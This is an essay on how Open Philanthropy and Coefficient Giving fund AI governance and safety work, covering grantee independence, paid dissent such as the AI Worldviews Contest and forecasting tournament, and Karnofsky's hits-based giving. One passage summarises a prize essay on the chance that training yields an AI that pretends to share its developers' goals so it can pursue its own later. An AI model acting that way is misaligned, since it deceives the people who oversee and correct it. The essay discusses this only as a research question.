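Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.84 million of general support from Good Ventures in 2023. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the gift would have covered more than four years at that rate. With that much funding in hand, Horizon could ignore its funder's wishes for years. However, the next largest gift that Grantable lists for 2023 was $125,000, so Horizon still depended heavily on Good Ventures, its first backer, even though it wanted many.

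### Paying for both sides of a policy debate

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's work on AI governance, gave the most convincing version of the reply in 2024. He said his team spends almost no time advocating particular policies. It funds many people and organisations to develop, debate and promote policy ideas. These grantees often disagree and sometimes advocate nearly opposite policies.

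A funder trying to impose a policy would have little reason to pay its opponents. Muehlhauser also gave a believable reason for restraint. His team did not know how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were most worrying or what would reduce them, so it had spent most of its money on training people and producing basic knowledge, and less on campaigns for specific measures. A funder that doesn't know whether licensing would prevent a disaster or cause one learns more from researchers who are free to reach either conclusion.

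The call for proposals fits this account because the research it invited included work arguing that a current policy proposal would be "unfeasible or unwise". Open Philanthropy also funded people who rejected its basic premises about catastrophic risk, which is a separate defence.

All this counts heavily against the idea that Open Philanthropy was buying conclusions, but less against the narrowing charge, which is partly about which questions researchers study. One grantee might want the government to license the most powerful AI systems, while another might think licences would entrench the largest companies without making anyone safer. They would disagree about nearly everything in the policy, but both would be working on how to prevent a catastrophe, and neither would be studying what a government owes to someone whose benefits an algorithm wrongly cut off.

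### Setting an agenda by choosing people

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far a funder can shape a field just by choosing people who already share its priorities.

Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants, half to study catastrophic risk and half to study other effects of AI. The funder supports 40 of the catastrophe researchers and 10 of the others, and all 50 do exactly the research they proposed. Catastrophic risk makes up 80 percent of the funded work, compared with half of the applications.

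Renewals can widen the gap. If the funder renews 90 percent of the 40 grants on catastrophic risk and 60 percent of the other 10, 36 and 6 remain, and catastrophic risk's share rises from 80 percent to about 86 percent. After another round at the same rates, it reaches 90 percent. Every remaining grantee could still truthfully say that nobody had interfered with its research.

This is why grantees' statements of independence prove less than they seem to. CSET and RAND are well placed to know whether Open Philanthropy pressured them, but much less able to know who else might have received the money or what those people would have studied.

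The CSET launch grant is a case where a funder didn't need to instruct a grantee because it chose one that already seemed to share its view. In 2019 Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful. It made the grant partly because it believed CSET shared this caution.

But the people the funder chose changed their views. By 2023 Matheny was recommending licensing to Congress. The funder had changed its mind as well, and in 2024 Muehlhauser was calling for substantial regulation of the leading AI companies. The grant records don't show whether the grantees persuaded the funder, the funder influenced the grantees, or both responded to the same rapid progress in AI.

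Several of the grants also involve the same few people. Matheny founded CSET and then ran RAND. Zwetsloot helped to launch CSET, got to know Open Philanthropy there, and then started Horizon, which has placed fellows at both CSET and RAND. CSET's first director of strategy, Helen Toner, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Few people may have understood both AI and Washington, in which case backing them repeatedly was sensible. But because of this overlap, the three well-funded institutions probably provided fewer than three independent views of what deserved study.

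Every funder, including a government research council, has to choose whom to support, and it would be strange for one to deliberately choose people it thought were wrong about what mattered. The objection is therefore more a reason to care how many funders are making these choices than a criticism of Open Philanthropy's conduct.

The effect may also be smaller than in the invented example. Organisations with general support hire people the funder never assessed, and their interests change. Open Philanthropy may have turned down many catastrophe projects for poor quality and supported a few good ones on other subjects. Coefficient Giving could check this by comparing the topics of the AI governance proposals it accepted and declined. The comparison would be better evidence than another statement from a grantee, but it would miss researchers who never applied because they could see that their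 subject was outside the call.

### The move to active grantmaking

By May 2026 Muehlhauser was describing a more directive approach. His team still funded outside proposals, often after "creative steering and reshaping" by the staff member who handled them, and still renewed grants, with a special interest in expanding the best performers. But it had shifted towards finding a gap, recruiting someone to found a project that would fill it, and helping that person start quickly.

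The team had used this method before, and both CSET and Horizon owed their start to the funder's money, but the method was becoming a larger part of the team's work. Muehlhauser expected that the people his team was about to hire would probably spend most of their time on it and the strategy work behind it.

Coefficient Giving originally hoped to accept applications to its open call indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time identifying and filling gaps themselves. It said it would probably open other calls, but not when. Muehlhauser would have preferred to keep the call open as well, but recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar granted.

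His main reason was that people were not submitting good applications for work he considered urgent. In late 2025 he wrote that no significant project was pursuing most of the activities likely to improve the outcome of transformative AI. His examples included policy work in important countries that other funders overlooked, software to protect AI models from theft, better tracking of AI incidents, and technology for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty. By the following spring he also thought less time remained for this work.

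Coefficient Giving has since made the approach more public. In September 2026 it described helping to set up missing organisations as "part of our jobs", which would have seemed out of place in the 2024 defence. The same month it called for people to found AI safety organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* lists initiatives and describes a network of talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving says people can also propose a new team within an existing organisation, so ideas can still come from outside.

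Muehlhauser's reason is good, within limits. The engineers who could build treaty-verification equipment mostly have other jobs and may never look at a funder's website, so waiting for them to apply would be a poor plan if the need is urgent.

But a shortage of good applications can have other causes. Some capable people may have considered these projects and decided they were not worth doing, which a funder would want to know before recruiting people for them. The call also discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad objectives and preferred researchers who worked with established institutions. This probably put off some founders, so the call was not a very good test of how many people would start something new if asked.

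More direction from a funder can broaden a field, as it would if Coefficient Giving paid for policy research in a country where nobody was doing any. A funder that searches for gaps may well produce more variety than one that waits for applications from people who have all read the same material. But the new projects will still reflect one organisation's view of what is missing, and its staff won't see a gap in a subject they don't consider important.

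### Old grantees and new ones

Most of the reply holds for organisations that have their own leadership, a history of choosing projects and several years of general support. CSET after 2021 is the best example, and GovAI is a reasonable one. The funder helped decide that these organisations would exist at their present size, but there is no good evidence that it ran their research.

Growth could weaken grantees' position. Coefficient Giving has encouraged strong grantees to bring it bigger plans. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what the funder had given it over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity and adding work on the economics of AI, which could broaden what it studies. But an organisation that triples in size on one funder's money also has more to lose when the grant comes up for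 renewal.

The reply mostly fails for a founder whom Coefficient Giving recruits to fill a gap it has identified, because the founder did not set the original agenda. Founders can still affect the project a good deal. Muehlhauser has said that staff reshape these projects around the founder's strengths and strategic views. Someone with a good job elsewhere can also refuse to take part unless the plan changes. But this bargaining power gives founders less control than they would have if they decided what to study.

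Grantees may also lose some freedom over their conclusions. In 2024 Muehlhauser said that most of the money went to talent and knowledge, and much less to advocating specific interventions. By May 2026 his list of wanted projects included some that would both build and advocate a particular technology, such as better ways to monitor the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. Coefficient Giving's staff would be choosing which ideas got an advocate, even though they would not do the advocacy themselves. An organisation that exists to promote a technology is also unlikely to publish a report saying that the technology doesn't work.

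New organisations might gain more independence over time, as Horizon did when it moved from the funder's own programme to a large unrestricted grant. But the 2024 call reserved general support for organisations whose plans closely matched their previous successes. If Coefficient Giving applies the same rule to the organisations it helps to design, they will qualify for the funding that lets them set their own agendas mainly by keeping to their original ones.

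## The reply that the funder pays for dissent

If a funder supports only people who already agree with it, letting them set their own agendas will not add much variety. Luke Muehlhauser addressed this worry in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded "hundreds of people who disagree with us in a major way" about the basic premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. He linked to only one example.

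The number is easy to believe, because Open Philanthropy had by then been funding work on AI for nine years and its larger grantees employ many people with many opinions. But a funder can pay people who disagree with it without paying for their dissent, just as a church school can hire an atheist to teach chemistry without funding atheism. To answer the narrowing charge, defenders need cases where the funder paid for the dissenting work itself, and it matters what that work disputed.

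### Four kinds of dissent

People who disagree with this funder may be disputing any of four things.

| Subject of the dispute | What a dissenter might claim | What the funder would do if persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the risk | AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction this century | Spend less on AI, or spend it on other AI problems |
| The policies that would reduce the risk | Licensing powerful models would make a catastrophe more likely | Back different proposals |
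| The funder's own conduct | Good Ventures has too much power over the people it funds | Change how it makes and explains decisions |
| The questions worth studying | Research should start from the people whom AI harms now | Pay for subjects outside its programme |

A funder could welcome some of these disputes and ignore others. An essay arguing that the chance of extinction is 1 percent instead of 10 percent still assumes that the chance of extinction is the right question. A funder could therefore pay for many such essays without answering the narrowing charge.

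Open Philanthropy funded dissent about policy, since some of its grantees advocated nearly opposite measures. However, Good Ventures has said it is not the right funder for some conservative advocacy. The other cases of dissent defenders can cite are mostly about the size of the risk.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that would influence its views on AI. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, set two questions:

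1. How likely is it that someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043?
2. If someone develops AGI by 2070, how likely is it that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

Open Philanthropy's essay contest was a smaller successor to one that the FTX Future Fund had planned before the fund collapsed. Open Philanthropy hoped that people who had started essays for the earlier contest would publish them. It defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about the cost of human labour or less. It defined an existential catastrophe as an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

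The contest received 135 entries and had six winners, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates. If people expected AI to make them far richer within 30 years, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save now, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money. Long-term rates were low after inflation, so investors apparently expected neither outcome.

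Quintin Pope's essay about evolution won the other first prize. Some researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow far beyond the methods that kept it safe, and they cite the abrupt rise of human abilities as a precedent. Pope thought this was a poor precedent. He argued that humans advanced so abruptly because they began passing on what they had learned to the next generation, which evolution had given them almost no way to do before, and that AI training has no similar gap to close.

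The second prizes, of $37,500 each, went to David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff. Wheaton estimated a less than 1 percent chance that training would, by default, produce an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. He argued that a system would probably understand what its developers wanted before it had any long-term goals that gave it a reason to deceive them. Freitas-Groff used the frequency of comparable past events to make a starting estimate of the risk from AI.

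The third prizes were $25,000. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Alex Bates criticised the way forecasters combine uncertain numbers. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe requires two independent things to go wrong, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10 percent or 90 percent. The four equally likely combinations give a combined risk of 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent. The average is 25 percent, but someone who hears only that figure will miss that the risk is 9 percent or lower in three of the four cases.

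All six essays gave Open Philanthropy reasons to worry less, and if it had accepted all their arguments, it would probably have cut its AI budget. Organisations rarely pay people $225,000 to argue that one of their main programmes may rest on a mistake. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to hear why it might be overestimating the risk.

Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument, that they sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly towards a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Schukraft also asked researchers not to treat the winning subjects as the ones Open Philanthropy most wanted people to explore.

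The contest did much less for people who thought the funder was asking the wrong questions. An entrant could question a concept such as AGI, because the judges would credit essays that clarified a concept or identified the point a disagreement depended on. But the essay still had to bear on when AGI would arrive or whether it would escape control.

A prize is also an odd way to support dissent. The prize money came to about $1,670 per entry, and 129 of the 135 entries won nothing. A prize suits people who already have a salary or have already written the essay. A sceptic who needs two years and a research assistant to test an idea cannot rely on a small chance of winning $50,000.

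### The forecasting tournament

Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy awarded a $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and improve predictions, for its report on a tournament about threats to humanity. Schukraft called the report "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and could earn money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Most of the questions would be settled within a few years or decades, but the best-known ones were about the end of the century.

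| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Few people changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

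The experts also had closer ties to effective altruism. About 42 percent had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. More than half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. These differences don't show that the experts were wrong, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it and to meet others who do. But a funder that takes most of its advice from people like them should want to know that careful outsiders gave a much lower estimate.

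Neither number is very reliable. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate extinction risk as odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees guessed that the wording affected the tournament's participants less, but few people have studied how to forecast such small probabilities.

The timing of the grants is good evidence for the reply. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* records $6,305,675 over three years for forecasting methods and a new platform, awarded in December 2022, after the tournament had finished but before the institute published its report. The report contained a prominent challenge to the funder's views. Open Philanthropy had an easy opportunity to punish unwelcome findings, but it gave the report a prize and later recommended another grant. Good Ventures' *Forecasting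 Research Institute — General Support* records that grant as $10,080,000 over three years, partly for research on the difficulties of forecasting existential risks.

But Open Philanthropy had not paid for the challenge in advance. It had supported planning work in 2021 by Philip Tetlock, now the institute's chief scientist, but Schukraft says it provided no money specifically for the tournament. So the criticism it valued most came from a project with other funding. That supports the claim that Open Philanthropy rewards good dissent after it appears, but not the claim that the dissent depended on its money.

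A smaller grant comes closer to buying an argument in advance, because Open Philanthropy paid for people to defend the sceptical side before it knew how well they would do. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project* describes a $150,000 grant, awarded in March 2023, to bring together forecasters who disagreed about the size of the existential risk from AI. The institute ran such a project that April and May, with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI, and tried to find out which beliefs explained their disagreement.

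### How the sceptical forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
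|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are poor results for the people whose scepticism the funder had rewarded. However, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also did about as well as the experts across all the settled questions, including those on renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

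The inaccurate forecasts about AI don't show who was right about extinction. Someone can expect AI to improve quickly and also expect people to keep control of it. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views of the long-term risks.

However, the superforecasters' own reasoning suggests that their estimate should rise. When the institute asked them to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI, from 0.38 percent to over 1.5 percent. Part of their optimism therefore came from expecting slow progress, and progress has been faster than they expected. Even so, 1.5 percent is only half the AI experts' original estimate.

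Rapid progress is even less of a problem for most of the contest winners. Wheaton, Pope and Cohen wrote about how AI would behave, not when it would arrive. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow described what markets expected, and that description could be accurate even if the markets were wrong.

A funder can pay for a challenge, consider it carefully and rightly reject it, which complicates the usual test of whether a funder listens. Open Philanthropy, for example, would have made a mistake if it had trusted the superforecasters in 2023 and cut its AI work because it expected slow progress.

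### The Princeton grant

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is probably the best-known sceptic with a grant from Open Philanthropy. In September 2024 it recommended a grant of $863,143 to Princeton for a project he led.

Narayanan disagrees with the funder about both the size of the risk and the questions worth studying. The CV of his co-author, Kapoor (2025), lists the book *AI Snake Oil*, the essay "AI as Normal Technology" and the *Wired* article "Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence". In the essay, the two compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and expect its effects to spread over decades as people and institutions adapt. With two colleagues, they have also written against using predictive algorithms to make decisions about people, the kind of present harm that critics say the field neglects.

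Open Philanthropy did not pay for any of that. Its grant was for a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) to measure how well AI can do AI research and development. The grant came through a call for proposals to test AI agents on important real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on that programme, according to its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. So the funder chose the general subject, and Narayanan proposed a project within it.

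The benchmark is still relevant to the disagreement. People expect AI to advance very suddenly partly because AI systems might take over the work of building better AI systems, so that each generation speeds up the next. A good test of that ability could show whether the worry is premature or urgent. If a sceptic builds the test and the scores are high, other sceptics will find it harder to dismiss them as the work of people who wanted to be alarmed.

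The grant shows that Narayanan's public views did not disqualify him, but not that the funder would pay for a book like *AI Snake Oil*. Kapoor has had other backers, including Mozilla, which gave him a $130,000 fellowship for work on technology policy in January 2025, and a Princeton centre, which gave him a $60,000 fellowship. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia published "AI as Normal Technology". The critique seems to have done well, and there is no sign that Good Ventures helped it.

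### Present harms and criticism of the funder

A search found no published grants whose stated purpose was to study AI's present harms, such as biased hiring software or wrongful decisions about benefits. Another search found no grants for criticism of the funder's own AI programme.

A failed search is weak evidence. Open Philanthropy describes many grants in a line or two, and general support can pay for work that no public record mentions. CSET has said that some of its researchers emphasise the harms AI causes now. Open Philanthropy's database also generally omits grants that other donors paid for on its advice. It says other donors accounted for about 15 percent of the money it raised or directed across all causes in 2024.

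At least two programmes could have supported work on systems already in use. In 2024 the funder invited proposals on the real-world impacts of language models. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that it also contributed $5 million to a $20 million safety research programme at the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. That programme covered systems that fail in conditions they were not trained for, as self-driving cars can today. But research on reliability leaves out much of what critics mean by present harms, such as software that treats people unjustly while working exactly as its buyer intended.

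Open Philanthropy prefers neglected problems, so it might also have avoided these subjects because other foundations were already funding them. That would be a reasonable explanation, but it would mean that the funder's support for dissent doesn't extend to the dissent that matters most to critics like Raji and Venkatasubramanian.

Criticism of the funder itself is a little different, because there is some evidence about the critics even when no grant paid for the criticism. Oliver Habryka, a frequent critic within effective altruism, agreed in a long reply to Muehlhauser's post that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. But he guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that publicly criticizing the foundation or Moskovitz could make a grant less likely.

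Habryka's own later experience fits the more generous view. In 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, a programme that will make AI safety grants and expects to give away $20 million in its first year. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* names Moskovitz among the programme's first funders, alongside Jaan Tallinn and others. Moskovitz evidently did not regard Habryka's criticism as a permanent bar to funding him. But Habryka was well known and had other backers, and a junior researcher who reads his warning has neither advantage.

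Muehlhauser also pointed out that several grantees regularly criticise the leading AI companies. This helps answer the suspicion that the funder protects those companies, but a grantee can criticise Anthropic regularly and still agree with Open Philanthropy about nearly everything. The examples also need checking, because a colleague's list of critical staff and grantees that Muehlhauser posted included two journalists from Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy had never funded. He withdrew them after Habryka queried one of the names.

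### How much of the money went to dissent

The known grants and prizes allow a rough comparison with the funder's AI spending.

| Grant or prize | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | Essays challenging the funder's estimates |
| Forecasting Research Institute, prize | $75,000 | A report on the finished tournament |
| Forecasting Research Institute, debate project | $150,000 | Sceptics and concerned forecasters arguing about AI risk |
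| Forecasting Research Institute, two large awards | $16,385,675 | Research on forecasting in general |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | $1,071,000 | Regular forecasts of AI progress and its effects |
| Forecasting Research Institute, two small grants | $160,000 | A study of accuracy and a forecasting benchmark |
| Princeton | $863,143 | A benchmark of AI's ability to do AI research |
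| Total | $18,929,818 | |

Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* states the panel's purpose and the amount of the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* describes one of the two small grants, which was for $100,000 and was made under the same call for proposals as the Princeton grant. Open Philanthropy lists the other small grant as $60,000.

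*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts about $46 million of AI safety grants from the funder in 2023, and Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 and 2025 add $519 million. Everything in the table comes to a little over 3 percent of the three-year total of about $565 million.

This count is generous because it includes all forecasting research as dissent. A strict count would include only the contest, the prize and the debate project, which together cost $450,000, less than 0.1 percent of the total.

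Both percentages are approximate. The 2023 figure comes from published grants and the later ones from the funder's account of its commitments, which may omit policy grants. The first large forecasting award also dates from December 2022. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the 2025 total at about $400 million, but the generous count is still about 3 percent with that figure. The table may also omit sceptical grantees, and Muehlhauser's "hundreds" suggests that it omits many. Those people would raise the percentage only if the funder paid them to develop their sceptical views, and he did not say that it did.

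A low percentage is less damaging than it looks, because producing arguments costs much less than technical research. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. That grant is nearly four times the total in the table, but that doesn't mean the funder should spend as much on essays as on computing.

Still, $450,000 would pay for only about three researchers for a year at $150,000 each. People who accept the funder's premises have had whole institutions to help them refine their arguments, gather data and answer objections, while most of the contest's entrants had one spring. If the sceptical case sometimes seems less developed than the funder's, this difference in resources may be one reason.

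### Whether the dissent changed any grants

Some readers of the contest results asked whether the funder had changed its mind. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy did not have a single view on these questions, and that people should not assume the entries had changed the judges' views much. Open Philanthropy had asked for the best challenges to its own position, so the winners were more sceptical than it was.

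Later spending supports the same conclusion, since the funder's AI budget has continued to grow rapidly. The head of its AI and biosecurity work explained the growth by saying that she now expected transformative AI to arrive sooner. She cited rapid gains in AI capabilities, AI companies' revenue, the spread of AI coding agents, and her own daily use of the technology. These are good reasons, but they all come from observing AI rather than from any challenge the funder had paid for.

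The clearest later change was in forecasting. Open Philanthropy started a forecasting programme in 2024 and gave the institute its second large award in that category. The institute's work may well have encouraged this, but the result was more research on forecasting, and the funder did not obviously change its view of which AI risks were important.

A funder could reasonably keep its grants unchanged even if it were convinced by an argument about the size of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $10 million programme would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, in a world of 8 billion people.

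| Chance of extinction from AI | Reduction in that chance | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 percentage points | 2,400,000 | About $4 |
| 0.38% | 0.0038 percentage points | 304,000 | About $33 |

Either way, the programme looks far cheaper than malaria prevention, which typically costs thousands of dollars per life saved. A funder that reasons in expected values could fully accept the superforecasters' estimate and still make the grant. The tournament's superforecasters seem to have reasoned similarly, because they also made AI a priority for additional resources despite their low estimate of the danger.

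The one-hundredth is the weakest number in that calculation. If the true figure were one-millionth, the cost per life would rise ten-thousandfold, to about $42,000 at the experts' estimate and $330,000 at the superforecasters', and the programme would look like a bad use of money. An argument that particular grants don't work could therefore change the funder's decisions much more than another argument about the size of the risk, but neither of the contest's questions asked for arguments about whether grants work.

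Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published an example of an AI grant that it made, changed or cancelled because of dissent it had funded. Such examples may exist, since staff can change their minds privately and the effect of an essay is hard to trace. They would support the reply better than a count of grantees who disagree.

In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what to fund if transformative AI arrives within a few years, a forecast that might be wrong. The other AI teams there hedge across several timelines. Coefficient Giving has not described a similar team to plan for Narayanan being right.

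## The reply that one decider backs unusual ideas better than a committee

Defenders of Open Philanthropy can argue that, even if it spent little on dissent, a more conventional foundation would have spent less. Many foundations and government agencies let panels choose their grants, and a panel tends to settle on proposals that none of its members strongly dislikes. Research whose premises or conclusions most people in a field reject may do better with one person who is free to take a chance on it.

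Holden Karnofsky made this case in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", his name for funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few enormous successes make up for the failures.

### Why Karnofsky wanted to take risks

Karnofsky began by comparing two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other would have a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. He considered them equally promising because the expected number of deaths prevented is the same (0.1 × 5,000 = 500). A funder that reasons this way has no general preference between safe and risky grants.

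Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy is risky. Foundations can support early and unproven ideas that governments and investors avoid. Venture capitalists work this way, accepting many failed companies for each very successful one. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist who paid for early work on the contraceptive pill. According to Wiblin and Harris, the pill's developers needed a $40,000 cheque from McCormick.

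These examples show that a lone donor can achieve a great deal, but not how often lone donors fail. Karnofsky acknowledged in the interview that the case studies he had learned from were cherry-picked. McCormick was also one donor among many in 1950s America, so if she had said no, the scientists could have asked somebody else.

If a few grants do most of the good, a funder should drop any rule that would have blocked them. Karnofsky rejected several rules for this reason.

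| Rule he rejected | His objection |
|---|---|
| Require strong evidence | Good evidence takes a lot of money and effort to gather, so it exists mainly for ideas that others have already funded |
| Seek a high chance of success | One large success can make up for many failures |
| Defer to experts and conventional wisdom | The most neglected ideas are often ones that experts do not yet favour |
| Avoid controversy | Attempts to change social norms or policy usually meet opposition |
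| Fund only what the staff can fully justify in writing | Staff would avoid good grants whose case is complicated |

He still wanted his staff to know what experts thought, and said it would be a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with the funder.

The part of the essay that matters most for AI governance is Karnofsky's advice that as few people as possible should set strategy and choose grants. He thought a compromise among many people with different views would probably be reasonable and easy to defend, but unlikely to be extraordinarily good. The best ideas often depend on years of thinking about a subject, and the person who did that thinking may be unable to explain it all to a panel.

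An invented example shows how compromise filters out unusual ideas. Five panellists score two proposals out of ten. One gives the unusual proposal a 10 and the other four give it a 3, for an average of 4.4. All five give the familiar proposal a 6, so it wins, even though the only panellist who was excited about either proposal preferred the unusual one.

Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to grantees, and advised funders to find strong leaders and give them money with few or no conditions. In his ideal grant, a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of a subject was excited about someone whose unusual approach might at first strike Karnofsky as strange or unattractive.

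All this is advice about how to run one foundation. But Karnofsky also wrote that he would be more optimistic about a world in which individuals pursue ideas that excite them, and the better ideas gain support over time, than about one in which people reach consensus first. A field where nearly everyone needs the same foundation's money does not much resemble the world he favors, which needs many people who can act without each other's permission.

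### Strange to whom?

Karnofsky admitted that his approach could trap a funder in an intellectual bubble. He used himself as an example, since he was part of the effective altruism community and lived with friends who shared his interest in it. If he had barred his friends from advising him or asking for money, he would have lost some of the advice he valued most.

He proposed that staff disclose their relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and ask colleagues without social ties to the applicant for their opinion. Even with these safeguards, he expected to recommend some grants that many of his friends strongly supported and that attracted little interest from anyone else. He thought that turning those down would mean giving up some of his best chances to do good.

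This concession exposes a weakness in the reply. In 2016 most philanthropists would have found research on AI catastrophe eccentric, but it was a familiar cause among Karnofsky's friends. A single decider can be bold about ideas that seem strange to the public but cautious about ideas that seem strange to their own circle. Critics of concentrated funding worry mostly about the second kind.

A decider may also have trouble learning what other people think. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that nearly everyone who advises a grantmaker wants money now or might want it later. He repeated an old joke that once you become a philanthropist, you never again tell a bad joke. He looked for program officers (the staff who find and propose grants) who worried about this and could get people to criticise them. Getting honest criticism is harder in a field with one main funder, because fewer people can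 be blunt without risking their funding.

### How much freedom program officers had

When Karnofsky wrote the essay, every grant still needed approval from both him and Cari Tuna. He hoped that the best-informed person on each cause would eventually make most of the decisions, and that he and Tuna would review them less closely as they came to trust that person.

By 2018 they had a formula for this, which Karnofsky called the 50/40/10 rule. It divided the money that each program officer recommended into three parts:

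- For at least 50 percent, the officer had to convince Karnofsky and Tuna that the grants were good, so that they could defend them to others.
- For another 40 percent, the two had only to find the grants "okay". They could see the officer's reasoning and imagine agreeing if they knew more.
- For the last 10 percent, the officer could send a very short email, and the grant went ahead after 24 hours unless someone saw a serious danger.

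An officer with a $20 million budget could spend $2 million almost alone and $8 million on grants that the approvers only partly understood. For most of the money, the officer wrote an internal case for each grant that included predictions about it and the best argument against it.

The lower standard for "okay" grants greatly improves the chances of unusual ideas. Suppose the officer and the two approvers each have an independent 20 percent chance of being convinced by an odd proposal. If it has to convince all three, its chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If the approvers only have to see the point of it, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing at least that, its chance rises to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8 percent. In the discretionary tenth, its chance is close to the officer's own 20 percent.

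Open Philanthropy in 2018 was neither a committee nor a single decider, though the rule brought it fairly close to Karnofsky's ideal. It gave away only $100 million to $200 million a year across all its causes. In May 2026, Muehlhauser expected that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and quite possibly more than $100 million.

Because several people direct that much money, one foundation could offer some of the variety of several foundations. But the same managers hire all of these grantmakers, who work from strategies their teams develop together. A researcher whose idea conflicts with one of those strategies may not get a very different answer from another grantmaker there.

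### The arithmetic of one, five and a committee

Suppose that any judge has a 20 percent chance of backing a particular heterodox proposal, and that each judge decides independently. A committee of five approves it if three, four or all five members are in favour. The chance of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058,

or 5.8 percent. With five separate funders, the proposal fails only if all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.8⁵ = 0.328. Its chance of finding at least one backer is therefore about 67 percent. The table adds a conventional proposal that each judge has an 80 percent chance of liking.

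| Who decides | Heterodox proposal | Conventional proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of five | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| One decider | 20% | 80% |
| Any one of five independent funders | 67.2% | More than 99.9% |

Karnofsky was right that a single decider backs unusual ideas better than a committee. Majority voting makes popular proposals more likely to be funded but leaves unpopular ones almost no chance, and a single decider is more than three times as likely as a committee to back an unusual proposal. But the chance that at least one of five independent funders backs it is more than three times higher still. His argument therefore supports having several funders who decide independently, rather than a committee or a single funder.

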